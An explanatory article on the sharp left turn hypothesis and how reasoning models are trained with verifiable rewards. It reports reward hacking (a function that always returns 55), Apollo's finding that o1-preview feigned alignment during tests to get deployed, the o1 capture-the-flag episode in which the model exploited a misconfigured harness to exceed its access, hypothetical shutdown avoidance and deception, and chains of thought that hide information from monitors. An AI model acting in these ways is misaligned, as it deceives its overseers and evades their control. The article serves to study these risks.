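# Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Models and the Sharp Left Turn Hypothesis

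## What the sharp left turn predicts, and how reasoning models are trained

The sharp left turn is a hypothesis about how an advanced AI system could escape its developers' control. The *Sharp Left Turn* page on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, describes a scenario in which a system's capabilities generalize across many domains during training, while the properties that kept it aligned at earlier stages fail to generalize with them. A system's capabilities are what it can do, and its alignment is the degree to which it pursues what its developers intend and keeps to the limits they set. A skill or habit generalizes, or transfers, when a system learns it in one domain and shows it in another without further training there.

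Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) at the time, proposed the sharp left turn hypothesis in his 2022 essay *A central AI alignment problem*. MIRI is a nonprofit that works on how to align very capable AI. Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, produce text by predicting it one small piece at a time, and in 2022 they learned mostly by imitating text that people had written. In late 2024, developers began to add large amounts of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In reinforcement learning, a system makes attempts and a reward strengthens whatever worked. Models trained this way are called reasoning models. They write a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

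Researchers disagree about whether reasoning training fits the sharp left turn prediction. Some think it leads toward the turn, some see steady progress that people can check as it happens, and some hold that the turn has not begun. Much of the disagreement depends on exactly what the prediction entails and what the reward in reasoning training strengthens.

### The prediction

Soares guesses that at some point one team will have a system that generalizes far enough beyond its training to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, well enough to threaten the whole world more or less alone. The system would not need training for its most skilled feats, just as humans landed on the Moon though natural selection had never favored skill at rocket engineering. Its alignment would prove shallow at the same time as its abilities leapt forward.

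Nate Soares argues that capabilities would generalize where alignment would not because good capabilities form an "attractor well", a basin into which systems slide from many different starting points. Training on many different tasks teaches a system the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, because the same logic underlies all the tasks, just as the same few laws of arithmetic apply whenever people pool or share out apples. A system trained on enough varied problems should therefore drift toward one general kind of competence, whichever problems its developers chose.

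This pull toward competence, however, does not determine the goal that the competence serves. A capable planner can plan toward almost anything, and Soares sees no similarly strong force pulling a system's goals toward the ones its developers intended. For example, an engineer with a false belief about steel builds bridges that fall, and those failures correct the belief. But an engineer who secretly wants something different from what the client wants can build excellent bridges for a lifetime, and no failure will correct that goal.

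Soares also makes a stronger claim, that sliding into the well damages the alignment that was there before. Suppose developers have trained a system to let people switch it off. If it reasons well about means and ends, it can work out that it will achieve very little once it is off, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown whatever its goals are. Philosophers and AI researchers call such a reason instrumental, because survival matters as a means even if the system doesn't value it for its own sake. Soares expects this instrumental reasoning to override the trained habit, just as learning arithmetic overrides a person's earlier mistakes.

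A fictional company, OpenMind, illustrates how this might look from inside a laboratory. OpenMind trains its systems in many video games and simulations, and finds that they readily pursue objectives described in English. It trains them to let certain characters remove them from a game, so that they will accept shutdown, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, so that they will keep their side effects small. It also finds that they answer moral questions as well as any other kind. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then one system undergoes the sharp left turn. Its training against a thinking error, such as persuading itself that bad outcomes are unlikely, still works because clear thinking is useful everywhere. Its training to accept shutdown stops working, and the system begins to avoid shutdown and to deceive its operators where deception helps.

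In the example, all of OpenMind's methods worked, in the sense that the behaviour the staff wanted appeared in every test they ran. Soares doubts that tests run before the turn are any evidence of how a system with a much wider range of action would behave. For the same reason, he gives little weight to a model's skill at answering moral questions.

His real-world example is human evolution. Natural selection shaped our ape ancestors only for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly the number of copies of one's genes that survive in descendants and relatives. Apes ate because they felt hunger and had sex because it felt good. These drives served fitness well enough, and apes could not have reasoned about fitness anyway. Humans can, but learning the theory has not made them eat and reproduce for the sake of gene copies. They invented condoms, and they resist anyone who would take away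 the pleasure of good food. Their intelligence extended from the savannah to chemistry and spaceflight, but their motives are still the drives that stood in for fitness in the ancestral environment.

Soares bases his claim that the change would be sudden on the same history. Animals' best performance on measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity improved slowly for a very long time, then rose sharply once humans began to build machines. Critics dispute how much natural selection has in common with training a neural network. Soares presents the case as the only real example of intelligence developing that anyone can examine, and says he is summarizing his view more than arguing for it. The essay gives one historical case and a mechanism that would explain it, but no experiment and no estimate of when the turn would come.

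By the turn he means an AI reaching intelligence general enough to be dangerous, of the sort that humans have and chimpanzees lack. Readers often take him to mean recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly uses its new abilities to redesign itself. He writes that this would be one way to take the turn, but that humans outstripped the other animals without being able to rewrite their own minds. He thinks the problem is about as hard as others that science has solved. He is pessimistic because he saw few people working on it and expects them to have little time once such systems exist.

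### Five claims

As a prediction, the essay is hard to test whole, because it runs several claims together. Two months later a group on DeepMind's alignment team, Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma, Ramana Kumar and Mary Phuong, took it apart. Their breakdown, which Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2022) published as *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, has three main claims and two optional additions to the first:

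- Claim 1: capabilities generalize far. A system performs impressively in many new domains for which nobody optimized it and without any tuning for them.
- Claim 1a (optional): the capabilities in the different domains all generalize at the same time.
- Claim 1b (optional): they do so in a discrete transition, and not continuously.
- Claim 2: alignment techniques that worked before fail during the transition, and people would need techniques of a different kind.
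- Claim 3: people cannot intervene in time, either to prevent the transition or to align the system through it.

The optional claims make the hypothesis more alarming, but it doesn't depend on them. If a system's abilities spread to new subjects one after another over several years, along a smooth curve, that would contradict 1a and 1b but not claims 1, 2 and 3. The word "sharp" refers mostly to 1b. Soares's own account describes a single leap and a bend in the curve of airspeed, which is close to making both optional claims. Evidence of gradual progress therefore counts more against his version than against the one Krakovna's group treats as the core.

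Claim 1 assumes that there is a core of general intelligence, a most effective way to update beliefs and choose actions. This is the same idea as Soares's well. Claim 1a follows if that core improves every skill at once. Claim 2 assumes that alignment has no such core. Claim 3 can come true in two ways. People may fail to notice the transition, because it is too quick or because nobody is looking, or they may notice it but be unable to solve the alignment problem before it matters. A very fast transition makes the first more likely, while the second requires only that the transition outpace alignment research.

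Krakovna and colleagues also propose mechanisms for claim 1. Most of them involve thinking that takes place outside the process that trains the system, just as human culture changes outside genetic evolution and much faster than it. A system might write notes to itself that accumulate over time. Training might produce a general method of learning that replaces a collection of narrow tricks. Another mechanism bears directly on reasoning models, though the group proposed it two years before OpenAI announced the first one. Some input, such as an explanation of how to reason step by step in a domain, might open up a faster mode of thinking. The computing power that once produced a day's worth of thought would then produce a week's, and control methods tested on the slower system might not work on the faster one.

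The group also gives a mechanism for claim 1b, which it calls a capability overhang. Many skills improve steadily but can't be used until the system gains one missing skill, which makes them all usable at once. Their example is situational awareness, a system's understanding of its own place in the world, including how people train and deploy it. A system that gains this understanding can use it to plan, and so gets more from abilities it already had. Charts of the individual skills would show nothing unusual before the change.

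One of the four later compared the breakdown with the more common view of how AI could cause a catastrophe. That view also needs claims 1 and 3, but only a weak form of claim 2, in which existing techniques somehow fail to carry over to more powerful systems. The sharp left turn makes the stronger assertion that the techniques are fundamentally inadequate for those systems. Evidence that an alignment method sometimes fails on a stronger model therefore supports both views, and distinguishes between them only if improving the method does not help.

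### Where reasoning models came from

OpenAI brought the new kind of training to public attention on September 12, 2024, when it announced its o1 model. On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, o1 solved an average of 74% of the problems in a single attempt, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-4o. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI attributed the improvement to large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought. Within days, analysts at CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, pointed out that OpenAI had disclosed little about the procedure.

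Most of what outsiders know in detail about how reasoning models are trained comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. It released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, along with a technical paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper that September. DeepSeek trained two models. R1-Zero learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, which makes it the cleaner experiment, and R1 went through several further stages that made it usable as a product.

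The method has since become the dominant way to turn a language model into a reasoning model, according to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In *Lecture 5* of his course on training language models, Nathan Lambert traces its spread through open models from Chinese and American companies up to April 2026. He adds that developers now usually combine automatic checks with other kinds of reward.

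### The training loop

Training starts from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3 Base, which could already solve some hard problems. It needed this ability because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes produces. R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

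The developers then collect problems whose answers a program can check. For mathematics, the model must put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, so a program can compare it with the known solution. For programming, a program runs the model's code on test cases. Because the rewards depend on these automatic checks, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

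The model makes several attempts at each problem. The attempts differ because a language model picks each token partly at random. One may set up an equation, another may try small numbers, and a third may go wrong in the second line. R1-Zero made 16 attempts per problem, each up to 32,768 tokens long at first and up to 65,536 later. Each training step covered 32 problems, or 512 attempts, and the run lasted 10,400 steps.

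The checking program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning inside marked tags, but placed no other condition on the reasoning. The developers supplied no worked solutions, and they neither rewarded good steps nor penalized bad ones. This is outcome-based training, which rewards only the result.

Finally, an update changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that chains which earned the reward become more likely and chains which did not become less likely. In its simplest form the rule is:

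change in parameters ∝ (reward − baseline) × gradient of log P(chain)

P(chain) is the probability that the model would write exactly this chain of thought and answer, given the problem. The gradient of its logarithm is the direction in which to nudge the parameters to make this chain more probable. The parameters move in that direction if the reward exceeds the baseline, and in the opposite direction, making the chain less probable, if it falls short. The bracket in front also sets how far they move. The rule dates from the 1990s and is called REINFORCE, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

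Training subtracts a baseline, usually the average reward, from each attempt's reward, so each attempt counts by how much better or worse it did than the model's usual result. Subtracting a constant does not change the update on average, because the probabilities of all possible chains sum to one and a uniform push on all of them cancels out. Training would therefore work without a baseline in principle, but rewards of 0 and 1 from a handful of attempts make the updates very noisy, and a baseline reduces the noise.

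If the model writes 8 chains of thought for a problem and 2 end in the correct answer, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s. The baseline is the average reward, 2/8 = 0.25, so each correct chain gets a weight of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each wrong one gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The weights sum to zero because the baseline is the average. A positive weight pushes a chain's probability up and a negative weight pushes it down, so each of the two correct chains gets a stronger push than each of the six wrong ones.

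DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), also divides the weights by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Here the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the weights become roughly +1.73 and −0.58, in the same proportion as before. GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the model and adds a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy. These refinements keep training stable but add no information about what makes a chain good.

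Each chain receives a single reward. The log-probability of a chain is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and simple versions of the training rule give every token the same weight. Training therefore strengthens a pointless detour in a correct chain and weakens a good first half in a wrong one. Over many thousands of chains these errors tend to average out, because helpful steps appear more often in correct chains. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) contains evidence that only a small fraction of the positions in a chain carry the useful signal, across models trained with three different algorithms of this family.

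The model learns from a problem only if some of its 8 chains succeed and others fail. If all 8 fail, the baseline is 0 and so is every weight, and the weights are also 0 if all 8 succeed. If exactly one succeeds, it gets +0.875, the largest weight a single chain in a group of 8 can have. Developers therefore sort their problems by difficulty, and Lambert reports that several teams keep only those the model solves between about 20% and 80% of the time. The model must already solve some problems before it can learn this way. Lambert gives this as one reason why the method took off when it did, since models before about 2024 seem to have been too weak for it.

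### A reward for the wrong reason

Now suppose the task is to write a function that returns any requested number in the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The check, an example from Lambert, is whether the function returns 55 when the input is 10. One of the 8 chains writes a correct function, another writes a function that returns 55 for every input, and the other six contain ordinary mistakes.

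| Chain | Passes the check | Reward | Weight (reward − 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 correct function | yes | 1 | +0.75 |
| 1 function that always returns 55 | yes | 1 | +0.75 |
| 6 functions with mistakes | no | 0 | −0.25 |

The correct function and the fake one both get +0.75. The update rule treats them the same because the reward is the only fact about a chain that it uses. Training therefore makes both kinds of chain more likely. Which kind gains more depends largely on how often the model writes each, since the update can strengthen only chains that appear in the sample.

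This is reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way the designers did not intend. It is easy when there is only one test case. Serious programming checks use many, and a function that always returns 55 would fail them. More tests make reward hacking harder, but the reward still depends only on passing them. A program can still pass by recognizing the test inputs and returning stored answers, or by interfering with the tests if it has access to them. Milder cases occur in mathematics, where a model that guesses correctly or makes two errors that cancel earns the same reward as one that gives a sound derivation.

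In the worked example, suppose none of the model's honest attempts succeeds, and one chain in 8 finds a trick. The trick gets +0.875, because no honest success raises the average reward. So training reinforces a trick most strongly on problems the model can't solve honestly. If all 8 chains later use the trick, every weight falls to zero, and training on that problem no longer does anything to remove it. That would take a better check or some other kind of training. How often this happens has to be measured by experiment. When OpenAI announced o1, it mentioned "interesting instances of reward hacking" from its safety tests.

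### Imitation and human ratings

Older training methods differ from RLVR in where the text comes from and in who or what judges it. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning are both imitation. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to make a vast amount of existing text more probable, and supervised fine-tuning does the same with examples of good answers that developers provide. In terms of the rule above, imitation uses the same gradient of the log-probability, but the text comes from people or other models, and its weight is always +1.

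Guo, Yang and colleagues at DeepSeek argue in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025) that a model which copies human reasoning can get no better than its examples. They trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on examples, because they hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning would restrict what the model tried. During training, R1-Zero's chains of thought grew longer, and it began to check its own work and try alternative approaches, though nobody had shown it how. At one stage it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often when it went back over an earlier step.

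R1-Zero's reasoning also became hard to read, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one chain. When training rewards only the final answer, readable reasoning has no advantage over unreadable reasoning that gets the same result. To fix this in R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the model on several thousand examples of conversational, human-style reasoning. It then added a reward for keeping to one language, equal to the share of words in the target language. This reward slightly lowered R1's scores, which DeepSeek accepted to keep the reasoning readable.

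Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that made chatbots polite and useful, is closer to RLVR. The model again writes its own answers, and the update rule is the same, but the reward comes from a different source. In the usual version, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Its predicted score replaces RLVR's reward of 0 or 1. This lets developers reward qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation of opportunity cost is clear.

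A reward model only approximates human judgement, and training exploits the places where the approximation fails. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), reward hacking is easier against a learned reward than against a program. The failures can be subtle. OpenAI's safety report for the full version of o1 (2024) warned that optimizing for user satisfaction could produce answers that are too agreeable or inaccurate. RLVR has the advantage here, as its users point out, because a program that compares two numbers takes little compute and returns the same result every time, and there is no reward model to mislead. But RLVR works only where a program can judge the result. A program can check a proof or a piece of code, but no comparable check exists for helpfulness, or for whether a model would let its operators shut it down outside the tests.

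DeepSeek's procedure for R1 shows how developers combine the two. For mathematics, code and logic, it used only rules, because it had found that learned reward models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training. For everything else, it built two reward models. One scored helpfulness and was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers ranked by another DeepSeek model rather than by people. It scored only the final answer, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The other scored safety, was trained on 106,000 labelled examples, and judged the reasoning as well as the answer. The last stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only for the final 400, because *DeepSeek-R1* reports signs of reward hacking when they ran for longer.

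## The case that reasoning training leads toward a sharp left turn

DeepSeek made R1's reasoning readable again, which slightly lowered its test scores. People who think reasoning training leads toward a sharp left turn doubt that such repairs will last. They worry because pretraining teaches a model to predict what a person would write next, while outcome-based training then rewards any text that ends in a right answer.

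### Away from imitation

Abram Demski, a researcher with a background at MIRI, makes this argument in *o1 is a bad idea* (2024). He starts with what went well before o1. MIRI had tried to express human values formally, because only a formal object can come with a mathematical guarantee. This is very hard, since human values involve almost every concept people have. Language models instead learned rough versions of those concepts from human text. Asked for a plan to make paperclips, GPT-4 doesn't propose turning the solar system into paperclips, and its plans to end cancer don't involve killing everything that can get cancer. Demski admits he would have expected it to be harder to build a system that understood and respected requests this well.

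Demski calls this informal alignment, and he thinks it is fragile. Researchers can alter an image so slightly that people see no difference but a model misclassifies it, which shows that the model's concepts differ from ours at the edges. A model that imitates people rarely reaches the cases where the concepts differ, but outcome-based reinforcement learning tends to find them because it searches for whatever scores highest. He concludes that o1's training brings closer a world in which "we have to get the value specification exactly right" to avoid catastrophe.

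In the Fibonacci example, few programmers would answer the request with a function that always returns 55, so a model that imitates programmers seldom writes one, even without a rule against it. Once the reward depends on a test, the designers have to write a test that rules out that function and every other trick, including those they haven't thought of. This is an argument for claim 2 of the 2022 breakdown, because imitation kept the model's behaviour within familiar limits and stops doing so when new capabilities come from another source.

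One reader objected that GPT-4's goals can't be inferred from its sensible answers, since a system with quite different goals could give the same answers. Demski replied that the distinction between a model's answers and its goals hardly matters at GPT-4's level, because the model isn't coherent enough to pursue a hidden aim around obstacles. He expects it to matter more as systems get smarter, and thinks it already does for o1, which he describes as "actively scheming to deceive".

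Some evidence for that description comes from OpenAI's September 2024 safety report on o1-preview, the early version of o1. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave o1-preview a goal, pushed it strongly to pursue that goal, and let it discover a file showing that its developers wanted something else. The model sometimes acted as the developers wished during testing so that they would deploy it, after which it could return to the goal Apollo had given it. The settings were deliberately simple, and because the goal came from Apollo's instructions, the tests showed that o1-preview could deceive in pursuit of a goal but not that training had given it one. Apollo judged that the model could not scheme in ways that would lead to catastrophe.

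### Why the chain of thought may not mean what it says

Demski's second argument is about chain of thought. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step often improves its answers. Nobody trained GPT-4 to write steps that would help it, so it processes its own steps much as it processes text from a user. If the steps help, the most likely reason is that they contain sound reasoning when the words are taken in their ordinary sense.

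This inference fails for o1, because its training "rewards any pattern which results in better answers". That pattern could be better reasoning, but it could also be a phrase that happens to put the model in a state where it answers well, whatever the words mean to a human reader. With enough training, the model could develop a private language. Demski quotes AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's remark that you can tell reinforcement learning is done properly when models stop thinking in English.

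Several readers suggested that OpenAI might also reward good intermediate steps, which would keep the reasoning understandable. Demski doubted that this would be enough. A reward for text that looks understandable removes only visible oddities, and a model can still carry extra information in ordinary-looking sentences. DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language, which is based on word counts, has this limit. A stronger remedy would be to have another program paraphrase the chain of thought as the model writes it, keeping only the meaning. This works only if the paraphraser varies the wording enough to scramble any hidden pattern and the text cannot manipulate the paraphraser.

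Other readers thought models would be more likely to keep reasoning in English than Demski feared. A model that backtracks still relies on its pretrained sense of which step should come next, and training that sense away would take a great deal of data. Mathematics might supply enough, because a program can check unlimited attempts, but much less data is available for many goals that are more ambitious. One reader added that a language invented for mathematics might be quite intelligible, since it would have to keep corresponding to proofs that a program can check.

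Another reader framed the worry as one of competition and ranked four kinds of system from safest to most dangerous. The safest are models with a little RLHF and plenty of ordinary software around them, followed by models that write long chains of thought under measures to keep the chains honest, the same models without those measures, and models that reason internally without writing any text. The reader predicted that the more dangerous kinds would be more capable, so companies would move down the list and explain at each step why it was safe enough. On this view, an honest chain of thought lets researchers notice when alignment has failed and try again, though it doesn't align the system itself.

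Demski argues from incentives and says only that a private language could arise "in principle". R1-Zero's mixing of languages was an early sign of the drift he predicted, and researchers have since measured the extent of such drift in other models.

### Getting capability from language modelling instead

In 2023, Nadav Brandes argued that language models were a relatively safe path to human-level AI. In *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* (2024), written three months after the o1 announcement, he argues that reinforcement learning removes that safety. He objects to what he calls open-ended reinforcement learning, which aims to make a model more capable by rewarding it for solving hard problems. He has no objection to RLHF, which he thinks mostly teaches a model to use its existing abilities for its users' benefit.

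He gives three reasons. First, a model that imitates human text is under little pressure to surpass human ability, while a model that learns from solved problems has no such ceiling. Second, outcome reward teaches planning. The final result determines the reward for every earlier token in the chain, so training strengthens early moves that lead to success much later. These can include strategic behaviour such as deception. Third, developers can no longer trust the chain of thought, for much the same reasons that Demski gives.

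The first reason is weaker than it looks. Predicting what an expert will write can be harder than writing it, so prediction doesn't strictly limit a model to human-level ability. The second reason follows directly from the update rule.

Brandes's longest exchange was with a machine learning researcher who thought that reinforcement learning makes models easier to align. The researcher imagined teaching modular arithmetic, such as finding the remainder when 6 + 2 is divided by 5, to a large model and a small one. The large model learns to give the answer directly. The small one can't, but it reaches the same accuracy when reinforcement learning teaches it to write out its steps. Developers can read those steps, and they can change one to something false and see whether the answer gets worse, which would show that the model uses what it writes. The large model does the same work in its internal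 numbers, where nobody can follow it.

Brandes agreed that written reasoning is safer than hidden reasoning, but said that a model can write out its steps without open-ended reinforcement learning. The researcher replied that such models would never be good enough at long problems, so companies would go back to building larger models that reason internally. The researcher was asking which kind of system is safer at a given level of capability, while Brandes thought the first priority was to stay below a dangerous level. He regarded the weakness of pure language models as "a feature, not a bug". Brandes's point is more relevant to the sharp left turn hypothesis, which concerns what happens when capability rises.

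Another commenter, Seth, pointed out that o1's training rewarded correct answers to questions rather than results in the world, so the classic worries did not fully apply. Brandes agreed that training on real-world results would be far more dangerous, and expected it to become common.

### The 2022 mechanisms

Krakovna's group at DeepMind listed ways a system's capabilities might suddenly generalize. Some closely resemble reasoning training, and others resemble it only loosely.

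The closest example is a faster mode of thinking, in which a model does a week's worth of thinking where it used to do a day's. In its 2024 report, OpenAI describes o1 as a transition from "fast, intuitive thinking" to a model that can also reason slowly and deliberately. The effect is similar, since the model does much more reasoning on each problem before it answers. But in the group's example, an input triggers the change unexpectedly, and the model does more thinking with the same computing power. OpenAI produced the change on purpose through training, and o1's extra thinking requires extra computation, which its operators can measure and limit.

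The group also feared that control methods would fail after such a change. But on the harder set of OpenAI's first tests on refusing harmful requests, o1-preview gave a safe response 93.4% of the time, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o. OpenAI attributed the improvement to the model's ability to reason about the safety rules. This is evidence that alignment did not fail when models began to reason, at least for behaviour that a refusal test can measure.

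Reasoning models only partly match the group's description of thinking that takes place outside the optimization process. While o1 works on a problem, it tries approaches, abandons some and revises others, and no training update directs that search. But the group's comparison is to human culture, which accumulates over generations, whereas a chain of thought does not change the model's parameters. A discovery made in one chain is lost unless developers train on it or the system can save notes for later. During training, moreover, the optimization acts on the chains themselves. Reasoning models that keep notes over long projects come closer to the mechanism the group described.

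The list also includes a general method of learning that replaces a collection of narrow tricks. R1-Zero's habits of checking its work and trying alternatives are general in form, since they could help with almost any hard problem. Only measurement can show whether they do help outside mathematics and code.

The overhang, in which gaining one missing skill makes many existing ones useful, fits what OpenAI observed in computer security. OpenAI reported that AI had been limited there by its planning and backtracking, and o1-preview was better than GPT-4o at dividing a task into parts and changing plans that failed. R1-Zero's progress on the AIME suggests something similar. DeepSeek gave it no worked solutions, so much of the knowledge it used must have come from pretraining.

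An overhang should also make many abilities usable at once, but o1-preview's results in security were modest. With 12 attempts per task, it solved 26.7% of high-school-level hacking challenges, none of the college-level ones and 2.5% of the professional ones. The group's example of a missing skill was situational awareness, and the evidence on that is mixed. Apollo found that o1-preview showed better self-knowledge than GPT-4o and reasoned better about its own situation, but o1-mini, a smaller model in the same family, showed no such improvement.

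These mechanisms concern only how capabilities might spread or jump. The group left its explanation of why alignment would fail for a later post, so a case based on reasoning training needs arguments like Demski's and Brandes's to connect the new abilities to a loss of control.

### The o1 security test

One incident in OpenAI's report became the standard illustration of that connection. The testers were running capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. In one attempt, a version of o1-preview without its final safety training faced a target that had failed to start because of a bug, which made the challenge impossible as designed.

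The model could not connect to its target, so it explored the test network. It found that someone had misconfigured the system that ran the challenges, leaving its controls accessible. It used them to find the broken target and briefly tried to work out why it had not started. When that failed, it launched a new copy with an instruction to print the hidden text, then read the text from the logs.

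OpenAI calls the model's behaviour in this episode "benign" and within the range of system administration and troubleshooting it expects from models, but also writes that the example reflects "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking". Instrumental convergence is the tendency for very different goals to require the same means, such as resources and access. The model had a goal, found it impossible, acquired more access than the task had given it, and used that access to reach the goal in an unexpected way. OpenAI adds that the security of its test system did not depend on the barrier the model got around, and that reasoning skills made reward hacking more frequent in vague or broken tasks.

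Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, took the episode as a sign of how capability works in general. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), he argued that there is no equally simple version of o1 that solves hard questions by trying, reflecting and trying again, but gives up when it meets a broken service. In his view, the same persistence solves the question and gets around the obstacle. One reader answered that developers could probably tune o1 to prefer solutions human raters would find unsurprising, and that "general intelligence" was too vague a label to rule this out.

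The evidence supports Yudkowsky's narrow point that better planning made the model better at finding routes its testers had not foreseen, but it gives less support to the idea that alignment failed. The testers had asked the model to break into a system and retrieve a text, and it did. Nothing in the account suggests that it was pursuing any other goal. OpenAI also describes a single attempt, by a version that had not finished its safety training.

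### Training that rewards persistence

Yudkowsky and Soares developed the point in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they describe o1 as behaving as if it "wanted" to succeed. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, part of the book's online supplement, explains why they expect more of this. They say an AI that could cure aging, for example, would need to be dogged and strategic, decide what it needs to learn, and run its own experiments. They argue that because companies want AIs that can solve such problems, they will push toward systems with these traits, whether or not they want the traits themselves.

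They stress that o1 had not trained as a hacker, but had learned to solve "generic puzzles", and that its driven behaviour developed automatically. If so, this is a small case of claim 1, a trait that appears in a domain nobody trained for. But OpenAI's report describes the training only as large-scale reinforcement learning for complex reasoning and doesn't list the problems, so outsiders can't tell how much of it involved computer systems or how far the trait generalized.

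Yudkowsky and Soares use "wanting" to mean reliably steering toward an outcome, with or without feelings. *The Road to Wanting* places this on a scale. A thermostat keeps a house within a temperature range but goes on heating forever if its thermometer sticks. Some digger wasps check their burrow again each time an experimenter moves their prey a few inches, up to forty times in one account, while wasps from another colony caught on after two or three. A beaver can probably notice that rotten twigs break and look for better ones. Each step up the scale handles more kinds of obstacle, as does a driver who learns the street map instead of memorizing the turns. Small improvements in planning therefore help, and a training process that rewards success will favor planning long before a system reaches human level.

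The reward does much less to determine what the system will plan for. Soares argued in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023) that an AI must robustly pursue some targets to perform well on long tasks, but that these needn't be the targets its developers trained it on. The supplement's page on what AIs steer toward gives the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might end up liking red barns, bright colors, smooth arm movements or approving looks from the owner. Each of these preferences would lead it to paint the barn red, so each would earn the same reward.

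This is the same gap that let the fake Fibonacci function earn as much reward as the real one, except that it concerns the model's motive rather than its answer. It also applies Soares's 2022 argument to a particular kind of training. Solving hard problems requires persistence, so training pushes the model toward greater capability, but the reward doesn't determine what goal that persistence serves.

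In *But some AIs partly think in English — doesn't that help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that readable reasoning helps people see warning signs, but point out that seeing a problem doesn't fix it. If developers train until the signs disappear, they may only teach the model to hide them. A more capable system might also cheat without ever having a thought that looks like cheating. It could model its situation and take the most efficient action by some measure, which might happen to involve deceiving its operators.

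### Dense and sparse feedback

The persistence argument depends on training leaving a system free to find its own means. In the comments on Demski's post, one critic denied that practical training would leave it that much freedom. The disagreement was about how dense the feedback is, meaning how often and how fully it guides the system toward a result. Dense feedback leaves little room to develop general strategies such as gathering resources, while sparse feedback, such as a single verdict at the end of a long task, reinforces anything that leads to success.

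The critic expected training feedback to stay dense because sparse feedback is inefficient. A system with almost no guidance needs enormous amounts of trial and error and mostly learns useless behaviour. Evolution could work this way because it had vastly more time and computation than the world economy can provide. Companies that used denser feedback would build powerful AI first. Their systems would still pursue some instrumental goals, but these would be tied to the training task and would not extend to taking power from humans.

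Demski answered with examples of sparse training that he thought might well work. A model could earn a reward only for a complete formal proof, only for winning a text-based game, or only for correctly predicting a piece of code's output. The critic then explained that he meant something much sparser, such as goals that take one to ten years with no reward along the way. Demski had been contrasting RLHF, whose rewards he considered very dense, with chess, where a program learns many instrumental strategies from wins and losses. "I still think o1 is moving towards chess on this spectrum," he wrote.

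The critic pointed out that chess programs have long been superhuman without seeking power over anyone, because chess is a closed world. Someone in the thread replied that language models deal with the real world, so a chess program's skill at maneuvering would be much more worrying in them. The critic accepted that realistic training would probably produce instrumental goals "at least in a local sense", but added that developers have a commercial reason to restrain those goals, since a system that leaves its task to gather resources is worse at its job.

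DeepSeek's publications support part of each position. R1-Zero got a single reward of 1 or 0 for an attempt that could run to tens of thousands of tokens, whereas a chess game usually lasts well under a hundred moves a side. Measured by choices per reward, reasoning training was already at the sparse end, though most tokens in a chain involve far less of a choice than a chess move does. RLHF also gives one score per answer, but that score depends on the whole answer, while a checking program ignores everything except the result. The critic is right that such an attempt is brief and offers nothing to accumulate, so a long-term plan would gain little. The dispute therefore depends on how long the training tasks become and whether developers add intermediate rewards as they lengthen them.

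### Thresholds

In the book's supplement, Soares and Yudkowsky separate their main argument from the sudden leap that Soares described in his 2022 essay. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* answers "Probably", for reasons that don't depend on any jump in the underlying trend. A nuclear chain reaction, for example, dies out if each neutron leads on average to slightly less than one new neutron and runs away if it leads to slightly more than one, and adding a little uranium moves the reaction smoothly across that threshold. Human brains are similar in layout to chimpanzee brains but three or four times larger, and they evolved to that size gradually, yet only humans went to the Moon.

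METR, a research nonprofit, measures how long a task AI systems can complete, and its measurements have followed a fairly smooth exponential curve. Some people find this reassuring, but Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a smooth curve can still cross a threshold. AI might cross one by gaining long-term memory, the ability to keep learning after training, or the ability to build better AIs. They say nobody knows where such a threshold lies or how close current systems are to it. This weakens their comparison with nuclear fission, because physicists can calculate the critical value for fission, but no one has a corresponding quantity for intelligence. Human evolution remains the only example of intelligence crossing such a threshold.

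Their main argument requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people, and they write that it "doesn't matter much whether that happens quickly or slowly". They care about thresholds because these shorten the time available to respond. If AI might pull away soon after it matches people, waiting for it to match them before responding would be too late.

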